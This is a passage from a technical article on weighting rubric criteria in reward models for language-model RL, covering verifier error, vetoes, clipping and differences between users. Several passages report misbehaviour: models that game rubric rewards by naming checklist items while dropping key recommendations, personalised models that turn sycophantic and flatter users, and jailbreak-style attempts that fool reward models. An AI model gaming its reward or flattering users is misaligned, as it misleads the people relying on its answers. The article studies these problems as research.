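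A model can also learn to predict the weights from the request. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes an early example, ArmoRM, in which a small network learns from preference data how to weight several attribute scores. The rubric writers trained by Lv and colleagues do something similar. Like an AI judge, such a model can weight the criteria for a new request, but unlike a judge, it learns the weights from people's choices. It also inherits the bundles in the data, which are harder to spot inside a network than in a list of weights.

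Preference data may even be more useful for finding criteria than for weighting them. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) used just 70 preference pairs to find general criteria, and gave them no numerical weights. Giving these criteria to a small judge model raised its accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 6.5 points, to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs reached 78.2%.

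### The missing three-way test

No published study appears to compare weights from a designed choice experiment with uniform and judge-assigned weights on the same criteria, or to train a language model on the weights from such an experiment. Existing work covers parts of this test. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) compares the weights that thesis supervisors state with the default weights of an AI grader, but doesn't infer weights from choices. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) works out in theory which comparisons a developer should collect.

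The closest precedent comes from reinforcement learning rather than language. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had language models propose a few measurable features of an outcome, such as the share of people who are critically ill during a pandemic and the strictness of a lockdown. A program then generated pairs of outcomes that differed on at most two features, selected the pairs for which preferences were hardest to predict, and fitted weights to the stated preferences.

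The researchers compared the fitted weights with a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description. They scored each reward by how closely its ranking of outcomes matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. In one task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, the fitted weights scored 0.85 and the written reward scored 0.27. In one of the traffic tasks, the fitted weights scored close to zero and the written reward again scored 0.27. A language model or a formula made all the choices, so the study provides no evidence about people. The researchers also did not test equal weights or train a policy on any of the learned rewards.

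A direct test on language model responses is within reach of a modest budget. It could use 20 kinds of request, with six criteria for each kind and the same verifier throughout, so that only the weights differ:

- uniform weights
- judge-assigned weights from the pairwise method of Yang and colleagues, with its ratio fixed in advance
- weights from a designed choice experiment, in which the criteria vary independently
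- weights from the same number of choices between ordinary responses

The last condition adds to the three-way comparison and would show whether the design is worth the effort. For each kind of request, 50 people who make such requests would make ten choices each. By the earlier approximation, these 500 choices would give a standard error of about 0.14 for each part-worth. With 20 kinds of request, each of the two fitted conditions would need 1,000 people making 10,000 choices, or about 330 hours of reading at two minutes per choice. A platform like the one Brauner built could generate the texts for the designed condition.

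The held-out test should use new requests and ordinary responses from the model that the developer plans to train, and the people who wrote the requests should choose between the responses. Suppose two sets of weights order 15% of pairs differently, and one set agrees with people 2 percentage points more often. An experiment would need about 2,900 random pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only the disputed pairs can show which set is better, so the researchers could score all the responses first and show people about 440 disputed pairs instead. With three sets of weights, every disputed pair without ties has two sets agreeing and one differing, so it counts in two of the three comparisons, and around 660 pairs could cover all three. Ties should get half credit. Leaving out one kind of request at a time would test whether the weights transfer to other kinds, without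 new data.

To test the training outcome, the researchers would train copies of the same model with GRPO, each with a different set of criterion weights, and repeat each run at least three times. People would then make requests and choose between two trained models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. About 780 choices per comparison would be enough to detect a 55% to 45% preference. The researchers should also record how often each trained model meets each criterion and how long its responses are. Weights fitted to ordinary responses could do well on the held-out pairs and still produce a worse model if training leads to responses that have only some of the features that always appeared together in the data.

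## Why a measured importance is not yet a reward weight

Suppose a well-run choice experiment confirms the weights in the drug-trial example: 0.5 for the dose, 0.2 each for side effects and jargon, and 0.1 for length. These weights describe the woman's trade-offs correctly, but a reward that uses them can still train a model badly. The most basic reason is that the verifier may be unable to distinguish a right dose from a wrong one.

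### When the verifier misses failures

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right doses but also 50% of wrong ones, and judges the other three criteria perfectly. The dose then scores 0.9 on average when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, a gap of 0.4. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* calls this gap the criterion's reward gain, and shows that a criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain:

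influence = wₖΔₖ, with Δₖ = E[score | met] − E[score | not met]

A weight of 0.5 with a gain of 0.4 has the same influence as a weight of 0.2 with a gain of 1.0, so the dose now counts no more than jargon. Response B, the summary with the wrong dose, earns 0.75 on average and beats Response A, which has the right dose but earns 0.65, even though the weights are right.

Real verifiers can be worse than this. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had a language model delete everything that a given criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the two verifiers still credited 93.1% and 95.0%. The differences between the two kinds of deletion imply gains of about 0.11 and 0.25, though the verifiers may do better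 on responses that were not selected for having earned credit.

Dividing each weight by its gain raises the dose's weight to 1.25 and restores Response A's average lead to 0.2, the same as with a perfect verifier. But A wins a single comparison only if the verifier accepts its dose and rejects B's, which happens 45% of the time whether the weight is 0.5 or 1.25. The larger weight also increases B's lead when the verifier gets both doses wrong, from 0.8 to 1.55.

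*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested this remedy on graded scores, which measure how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" as the verifier's answer. The researchers used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that they averaged 0 on responses that fail it and 1 on responses that meet it. A response that meets more criteria should rank higher. The table gives the percentage of groups in which every response was ranked correctly, for two verifiers.

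| | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.3 | 84.9 | 14.9 | 37.0 |
| Equalised gains | 70.3 | 79.1 | 12.4 | 22.0 |
| Clipped scores | 77.2 | 85.4 | 16.1 | 42.1 |

Equalising the gains made the rankings worse in all four cases, because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random error. A typical error of 3 points becomes 0.15 for a criterion with a gain of 20 but 0.75 for one with a gain of 4. The criteria that the verifier judges least reliably then add the most noise.

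Clipping limits extreme scores so that a single very confident verdict can't outweigh several ordinary ones. For each group of responses, the method sorts all the scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Training with clipped scores raised a model's result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training with raw scores raised it only to 45.8.

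Clipping doesn't help with yes-or-no verdicts, because they have no extremes to clip. For these, the developer needs a better verifier. Fan and Yoon ask the judge whether the response meets each criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. Removing these checks together with a cap on unsupported claims lowered scores by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another.

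### Correct weights on PointRubric

PointRubric also provides a test in which the correct weights are known. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built it in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each prompt has two "hard" criteria for mandatory constraints, worth three points each, and four "soft" criteria, worth one point each. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compared these official weights with equal weights and with weights that a small network learned from labelled examples. The right order is the order of the official totals, so the official weights are correct by definition. The table shows six of the ten combinations of verifier and scoring method, again as the percentage of groups in the right order.

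| | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, raw scores | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B, yes-or-no verdicts | 30.7 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, clipped scores | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw scores | 81.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, yes-or-no verdicts | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, clipped scores | 81.0 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

Over all ten combinations, the official weights beat equal weights four times, lost four times and tied twice. So even correct weights don't reliably improve the ranking when the scores contain errors. The differences are small, though, with the largest loss being five of the 521 test questions. With yes-or-no verdicts, which most rubric rewards use, the official weights helped with both verifiers, perhaps partly by breaking ties.

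The choice of weights could also make little difference in this dataset. Each prompt has one response that earns all ten points, one that earns at most three, and two that mostly fall in between, so many pairs would be ranked the same way under any sensible weights. No users took part. The dataset's creators fixed the three-to-one ratio, and GPT-4o decided which responses met which criteria. The result is a reason for caution about verifiers, but it isn't evidence that users' priorities are unimportant.

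### Criteria that don't separate the responses

Under GRPO, a criterion cancels out when every response in the group meets it or every response fails it. This is common. In tests by Yazdani and colleagues, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the dataset and the model. If all 16 summaries get the same verdict on the dose, half of the reward's weight has no effect. That does no harm when the dose is right, but when it is wrong, the model learns nothing about the requirement the woman cares about most, and training improves only the wording and length of summaries she can't use.

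Between these extremes, a criterion's effect on the ranking grows with its weight times the standard deviation of its verdicts. If one summary in 16 has the wrong dose and half the summaries meet the jargon criterion, this product is 0.12 for the dose and 0.10 for jargon. Pajala and colleagues found that people's own judgments of importance followed a similar product. A developer who uses such judgments as weights may therefore count variation twice.

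Yazdani and colleagues drop the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from educational testing, where questions differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality z, and that the probability of meeting criterion k is

P = Φ(aₖ(z − bₖ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty bₖ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination aₖ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A network predicts both from the text of the request and the criterion, and keeps updating during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together, given a bell curve around zero as the starting assumption.

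This reward doesn't measure importance. Suppose the word limit is easy for the model (b = −1), avoiding jargon is of medium difficulty (b = 0) and the dose is hard (b = 1), all with a discrimination of 1 and a starting curve with variance 1. A summary that misses only the dose gets a reward of 0.34, while one that misses only the word limit gets 0.25, because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor response. A higher discrimination for the dose could reverse this order, but the calculation doesn't use the woman's priorities.

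In the main comparison, a model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with the usual weighted sum. On medical and science requests, the gains reached 5.6 points for harder criteria. But with two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. A clearer benefit is that the method could judge only the most informative half of the criteria and still come within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging. These results measure criteria met and points earned, not users' choices. The theory also assumes that every criterion reflects one shared quality, which is least plausible when requirements conflict, as brevity and completeness do.

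A method called POW3R starts from the assigned weights, so it at least leaves a place for measured importance. It then gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary more within the group (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). In the comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than the ordinary weighted sum.

Fan and Yoon adjust weights by failure rate instead. Each criterion starts with a weight ω for its severity, from "nice to have" to "contraindication", and its current weight is ω exp(τ). After each stage of training, the method updates τ for groups of similar criteria:

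τ ← τ + η(L − L̄)

where L is the group's failure rate, L̄ is the average over groups and η sets the step size. Limits on τ keep a minor criterion from overtaking a more severe one of the same kind. The two approaches treat hard criteria very differently:

| Responses that meet the criterion, out of 16 | Variance of verdicts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
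| 15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weight of a criterion that every response fails has no immediate effect, but it gives the first response that meets it a bigger lead over the others. Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered scores by 3.2 and 4.4 points on two medical benchmarks. Changing the weights mattered more on one benchmark, and changing the wording mattered more on the other. These results come from one training run per setting.

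Keeping the order of the weights doesn't preserve the trade-offs between them. If the weight on the dose falls to 0.36, while the weights on side effects and jargon rise to 0.24 each and the weight on length rises to 0.16, the order is unchanged, but Response B now beats Response A by 0.64 to 0.60. The adjusted weights aren't better estimates of importance either. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model with the final rubric from the start, it recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the original gains. The adjustments had probably helped because they followed the errors the model was making at the time.

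### Many small credits

Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, and a model can earn a high reward by meeting the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer that does both scores about six points higher.

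Giving more weight to the criteria that matter most didn't improve the score. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, set those of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalised needless tests. After training, the score on physicians' criteria was 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. Regrouping the criteria so that they had to be met together raised it to 34.9.

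Grouping requirements changes how much each improvement adds to the expected reward. Suppose a response earns 0.7 only if it both gets the dose right and lists the side effects, whereas a plain sum would give 0.5 for the dose and 0.2 for the side effects. The model gets the dose right 20% of the time and lists the side effects 90% of the time, independently. Listing the side effects 10 percentage points more often then adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.014 to the expected reward, compared with 0.020 in the plain sum. Getting the dose right 10 points more often adds 0.063, compared with 0.050, so grouping increases the gain from fixing what the model usually gets wrong.

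Another idea is to put more weight on criteria that describe what to avoid. These are rare. In RubricHub, a widely used training set, only 8.6% of criteria ask the model to leave something out, while 90.2% ask for some content. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model increase the weights of the avoidance criteria and trained a small model on medical requests. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model. The last row of the table is the researchers' own reward, FORK.

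| Reward | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench | Average length, RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weighted sum | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier avoidance criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

With more weight on the avoidance criteria, the responses were still almost four times as long as the untrained model's and still lost more than nine in ten comparisons. This is probably because an avoidance criterion can penalise only the faults it names, and a model can add wrong or useless material in many other ways.

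FORK penalises such material directly. A grader splits the response into sentences and finds the share P that are both factually correct and needed for some criterion. The reward combines P with the weighted share of criteria met, R. In its simplest form it is

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If R is 0.8 but P is only 0.2, the reward is 0.32, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. Measured importance still affects the reward, because the weights determine R.

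### Vetoes

A stricter option is to let one failure cancel all other credit. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, uses

reward = G × Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

where G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. With the dose as a mandatory criterion, Response A keeps its 0.70 and Response B gets nothing. Other rewards draw the line elsewhere:

- *CARE* (2026) applies the veto to constraints added to stop a model from exploiting the rubric.
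- Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, cancel credit when a response commits a listed error, such as describing something that isn't in the image.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so it forgives a single partial failure.

A weight above 0.5 would also rank every summary with the right dose above every summary with the wrong one. But with a weight of 0.6, making a summary with the wrong dose shorter, plainer and more complete can still raise its reward from 0 to 0.4, whereas a veto keeps the reward at 0 until the dose is right.

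That is also the veto's main drawback. If the model gets the dose right 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no right dose. Every response in those groups gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from them. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail requirement, about two thirds of groups had identical rewards. A veto also makes verifier errors more harmful. If a verifier has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing each of five mandatory criteria, 41% of responses that meet all five get zero.

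A veto represents users better than a large weight only if they would reject the response however good the rest of it was. The earlier questions about refusals to trade can reveal this. The veto should apply to a particular failure rather than a whole topic, because a dose ten times too high makes the summary unusable, while a rounding error may only make it slightly worse. The verifier also has to be reliable on the mandatory criterion, and the model has to meet that criterion often enough to learn. Until the model does, a developer could use a large weight instead.

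### Measure, correct, then adjust

A developer should first measure importance, using failures as large as those the model produces. Requirements that users refuse to trade off become vetoes, and the rest get weights. The developer should keep these weights unchanged as a record of what users want, even if the weights used in training change.

The next step is to test the verifier on 100 summaries with the right dose and 100 with the wrong one, which would estimate a gain of 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.06. A gain that low means a better check is needed, such as a program that compares the dose with the one in the trial report. Clipping is worth trying for graded scores. Dividing the weight by the gain is a last resort because it doesn't correct the wrong verdicts.

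Adjustments for training should come last because they depend on the verifier's verdicts. Suppose 60% of summaries have the wrong dose, and the average criterion fails 40% of the time. A verifier that accepts half of the wrong doses and rejects a tenth of the right ones would produce a measured failure rate of 34% for the dose. A rule that raises the weights of criteria that fail more often than average and lowers the others would then lower the dose's weight when it should raise it.

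None of the training methods described here started from importance measured from users, so it is not known how well this sequence works in practice. After each adjustment, a developer can at least check that the reward still ranks pairs such as A and B as users do. The developer should then score the finished model's responses with the original weights or, better, ask users to choose between those responses and the responses of a model trained without the adjustments.

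## What differences between users imply

So far, everyone in the drug-trial example has had the same part-worths. Real users disagree about what matters, and a reward with a single set of weights has to serve all of them.

Suppose 60% of the people who ask for such summaries have the usual part-worths, and the other 40% mostly want something their relatives will read, perhaps because a pharmacist will review the dose anyway. As before, Response A has the right dose but is long and full of clinical terms, while Response B is short and plain but has the wrong dose.

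| | Dose | Side effects | No jargon | Length | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 60% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Second group, 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Average user | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 2.64 |

Most users prefer A, but only by 0.8, while the rest prefer B by 2.8, so B has the higher average value, by 0.64.

A developer who doesn't know about the groups would fit one logit model to everyone's choices. The first group chooses A 69% of the time and the second 6%, which makes 43.7% overall. The pooled model therefore estimates B's lead as ln(56.3/43.7), or 0.25. B's actual lead in average value is 0.64, and the estimate is too small because the logit curve flattens towards its ends. If the second group preferred B by 5 instead of 2.8, B's average lead would rise to 1.52, but its share of the choices would rise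 by only two percentage points.

With some other proportions, the pooled model ranks A and B in the wrong order. If the first group made up 75% of users, B would still have the higher average value, by 0.10. But users would choose A 53% of the time, and the pooled model would put A ahead by 0.13.

The pooled model does better on the weights. Fitting it to everyone's answers to the four questions in the earlier experiment gives shares of 36% for the dose, 13% for side effects, 28% for jargon and 23% for length. The true averages are 34%, 16%, 28% and 22%, so the pooled weights describe the average user quite well, but neither group has weights like these.

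### Three models of disagreement

Mixed logit keeps the logit formula for each person but lets the part-worths vary between people. The researcher chooses the shape of the distribution, usually a bell curve for each part-worth, and estimates its mean and spread. The probability of choosing A is then an average over the population:

P(A) = ∫ P(A | β) f(β) dβ

Here β is one person's list of part-worths, f(β) describes how common that list is, and P(A | β) is the ordinary logit probability. If f is a bell curve, it has no end points, so it implies that a few people would prefer the wrong dose unless the researcher rules this out.

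The latent class model from the discussion of non-attendance replaces the bell curve with a few groups, and the integral with a sum:

P(A) = Σ π_c P(A | β_c)

where π_c is the share of users in class c. The example above is a latent class model with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The model assumes that everyone in a class has the same part-worths, and the researcher has to decide how many classes there are.

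A latent class model can also estimate which class a particular user belongs to. A new user has a 40% chance of being in the second group. If she picks B over A, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.4 × 0.94 / (0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.31) = 0.67

If she picks the short, plain summary in two more pairs like this one, the probability reaches 95%. If she had picked A in the first pair, it would have fallen to 5%. A few choices are enough here because there are only two groups and they are so different.

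Hierarchical Bayes estimates the population's distribution and each person's own part-worths together. It treats the population as a starting guess about the person, which the person's choices then revise. For a single part-worth with a bell-shaped distribution, the result is approximately

estimate = c × (value from own choices) + (1 − c) × (population average), with c = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation between people and SE is the standard error of the value from the person's own choices. Suppose the population average for the dose is 1.36, τ is 0.8, and the woman's own choices point to 2.0. The standard errors below use the approximation from the choice experiment.

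| Her choices | Standard error | Weight on her own choices | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 39% | 1.61 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 1.82 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 93% | 1.95 |

When a person has made few choices, the estimate stays near the average, which reduces error for most people but hides unusual tastes. If ten choices from someone in the second group correctly indicated 0.4, the method would still estimate about 1.0. The penalty Liang and colleagues used for their retail tasks works the same way.

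### A forecast from Arena votes

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas fitted a mixed logit to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and pick one, declare a tie or reject both. The researchers measured each response's length, formatting and tone, and had another language model score its accuracy. They also let tastes vary with the kind of prompt.

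Accuracy matters most to the average user, but users differ in how much they value it and in their style preferences. A user with average tastes picks a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, yet the model implies that 42% of users prefer the response without the table. It also implies that 46% dislike emoji, 9% prefer shorter responses and 16% give accuracy no weight.

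For tables, the fitted bell curve has an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation between users of 0.78, so 42% of it lies below zero. The researchers calculated that share from the curve and did not count the users below zero. The model also treats every vote as coming from a different person, so the estimated spread in tastes comes from the pattern of votes across the whole sample.

Fradkin and colleagues then asked how much a company could gain by using information about these tastes. They collected responses from ten models to 4,916 prompts and drew 1,000 simulated users from the fitted distribution. For each user and prompt, a program picked one of the ten responses, and the researchers calculated how often the user would prefer it to the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

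A program that saw the prompt and the responses but knew nothing about the user won a predicted 54% of the time. One that also knew the user's tastes exactly won 65%. Their utility gains over Gemini were 0.25 and 0.81, so 69% of the larger gain came from knowing the user's tastes. A program that knew those tastes still won 61% of the time when it picked from ten responses that all came from Gemini.

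In practice, a company has to learn users' tastes. The researchers simulated this with a Bayesian method much like the one above, which started from the population's distribution and updated it after each choice. After ten choices, the method had closed 29% of the gap in utility between the program given only the prompt and the one given the user's tastes. After forty, it had closed 58%, and the win rate had reached 60%.

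These programs need ten finished responses for every prompt. When a program had to use 40 past choices to pick a model before any response existed, its win rate was only 53%, or 54% if it also used the prompt.

### Results with real users

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM survey to test whether information about a person improves predictions of that person's ratings. For each of 1,309 people with at least four conversations, they predicted how the person would order the responses in a conversation not used to fit the model. A pooled model, with the same weights for everyone, ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly.

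| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add requests the person made in feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal data | +1.11 |

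The requests in people's feedback were the only kind of personal information whose benefit had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. Improving the shared model helped about eight times as much.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later to try models adapted to them. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings from the original survey. They trained another on the same ratings with a short learned code for each participant, so that it could respond differently to each. The third model was an ordinary Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. Each participant talked to these three and to the generic model without knowing which was which.

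| | Chosen after the first response | Rating out of 100, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement in ratings came from training on people's ratings at all, and about a quarter came from the personal codes. The two trained models differed by about 1.5 points, which was only just statistically significant. Outdated preferences probably don't explain why the difference was so small, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still applied.

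Both trained models also wrote longer responses, which people tend to choose. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with personal codes kept a significant advantage over the generic model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. This suggests the codes captured more than a taste for longer text. But both trained models were also more sycophantic, and participants rated sycophantic responses higher. Personal weights learned from ratings could therefore teach a model how to flatter each user.

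### Why the forecast looks so much better

The Arena forecast and the PRISM results measure different things. A win rate compares the best of ten responses with a fixed alternative, and choosing from ten amplifies the effect of small differences in taste. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model orders two given responses correctly. A small gain in accuracy could therefore go with a larger gain in win rate. But when real users in PRISM-X compared the models directly, personalized training brought only a small benefit.

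The simulated users in the Arena study follow the fitted model by construction, so the study can't show whether real users do too. *PRISM-X* tested a different kind of simulation, in which GPT-4o played each participant. On average, GPT-4o's rankings of the four models closely matched the human ones, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But when it read a participant's real conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. One version of the simulation also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, so simulated users can match real ones on average and still give the wrong answer about personalisation.

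The difference between known and estimated tastes accounts for part of the gap. The Arena study's win rate falls from 65% to 60% when the program has to learn tastes from 40 choices, and PRISM participants provided much less data, with a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.02. A correlation this low can occur even when people's tastes differ. When the researchers simulated people whose tastes differed by the fitted amounts, the correlation was still no more than 0.04, and doubling the differences raised it to at most 0.13.

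Short histories are probably not the whole explanation, though. Each conversation has nearly four rated responses, so each person's other conversations contain about 13 independent comparisons. In the Arena simulation, ten comparisons were enough to close 29% of the gap. If PRISM participants' tastes were as varied and stable as the Arena simulation assumes, the weights learned from their other ratings should have helped at least a little.

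Users' tastes may be less stable than the simulation assumes. Someone may want a table when comparing phones but not in a letter of condolence. The Arena model accounts for such changes only through three scores that summarize the prompt, and treats the rest as differences between people. Fradkin and colleagues say they can't separate changes in one person's tastes from differences between people, because most votes aren't linked to a person. Chen and colleagues can, and found that for most features the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people.

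Changes in each person's tastes matter more for predicting choices than for the headline percentages. If they accounted for half of the variance in the taste for tables, the share of users who usually prefer no table would fall only from 42% to 39%, but a user's past choices would be much less useful for predicting the next one.

The two datasets also differ in the kinds of responses people judged. In the Arena study, people's preferences differed most on links, emoji and tables. The models in PRISM had instructions to answer in under 50 words, which leaves little room for a table. Longer responses from current models might therefore reveal more stable differences between users.

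The 65% is best treated as a ceiling for a company that knows each user's tastes perfectly and can pick from ten responses. The 0.13 points are what was possible with a few short conversations and 2023 models. A study following the same people over hundreds of choices would show which figure is closer to what ordinary users would experience.

### Whose weights a shared reward should use

Many developers train only one model, and even a company that personalises its models needs default weights for new users. If users disagree about how much each requirement matters, someone has to decide whose priorities count.

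Economists usually average the weights across users. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) justifies this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The average takes into account how strongly people feel, so 40% of users who care a lot can outweigh 60% who care a little. If the developer doesn't know which user will ask next, choosing by the average weights also gives the highest expected value. In the example, the average weights favour B.

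The main objection is that strength of preference is hard to compare between people. Someone who chooses consistently gets larger part-worths than someone who is tired and chooses less consistently, even if both care equally. Dividing each person's part-worths by their total gives everyone equal influence, but it removes real differences in how much people care. In the example, both groups have a total of 4.0, so the average weights are the same with or without this division.

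The average is also hard to estimate from pooled data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that pooled preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. They describe an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's choices teaches the assistant to leave the grants out, which saves most students a little reading but may keep others from affording college. They also proved that no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

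Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled estimate goes wrong because, under certain assumptions about the data, it gives each user a weight that depends on p(1 − p), where p is the user's probability of choosing the first option. For the choice between A and B, p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the first group and 0.05 for the second, so a user who feels strongly has about a quarter of the influence of one who doesn't.

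The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, picks the utilities that agree with as many choices as possible, ignoring how lopsided the choices are. It recovers the right order if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test with AI personas based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But the two groups in the example are not symmetric. If the first group makes up 75% of users, the sign estimator favours A, the same mistake the pooled logit makes.

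Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the mistake can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. Distortion depends on β, which measures how sharply choices respond to utility when utility is scaled from 0 to 1. Values in the drug-trial example run from 0 to 4, which corresponds to a β of 4. At that β, if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 48% of the best achievable average utility.

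Standard training on pooled comparisons can do much worse than this limit, especially when the developer keeps the model close to its starting point, as most do. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. Its goal is a model whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any alternative. These results describe the worst possible population, and a typical one could lose far less. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies a case closer to rubrics, in which each user's utility is a weighted sum of shared features. The guarantee can then depend on the number of features instead of the number of options, which helps because a rubric might have ten criteria while the possible responses are endless.

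Asking each user more than once makes the average easier to recover. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, analyse repeated comparisons of the same pair by the same user. One of their methods scores W wins in d comparisons as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

and averages this over users, after dividing by β. More repetitions bring the expected score closer to the true difference in utility. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. When the first group makes up 75% of users, this method puts A and B in the right order on average once each user has compared them 11 times.

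Few users will do that, and those who did would remember their earlier answers, whereas the theory assumes that answers are independent. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's data from January 2024 contain fewer than three votes per user. A choice experiment can instead test the same trade-off with different texts and record who made each choice. A developer who wants average weights should therefore collect several choices from each person and fit a model that allows for differences between users, even if the final reward has only one set of weights.

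A developer can still look for disagreement when the data doesn't record who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* presents a method that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A standard reward model gave the higher score to a harmful response in 25% of attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13%, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary requests.

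Following the majority avoids comparing how strongly users hold their preferences. The reward would use the first group's weights, and A would win. With only two options, nobody gains by exaggerating, because a strong preference counts the same as a weak one. But the second group would get summaries it values at 0.8 instead of 3.6, so that everyone else could gain 0.8. Counting choices also doesn't reliably identify what the majority prefers. Although 60% of users prefer A, B wins 56% of the choices, because the first group's weak preference makes its choices noisier.

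Another approach is to protect whichever group does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts users into groups with a method similar to latent classes, except that it assigns each user to exactly one group. It fits a separate reward for each group and trains the model on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. In the drug-trial example, the worst-off group gets 0.8 from A and 2.0 from B, so this rule also picks B.

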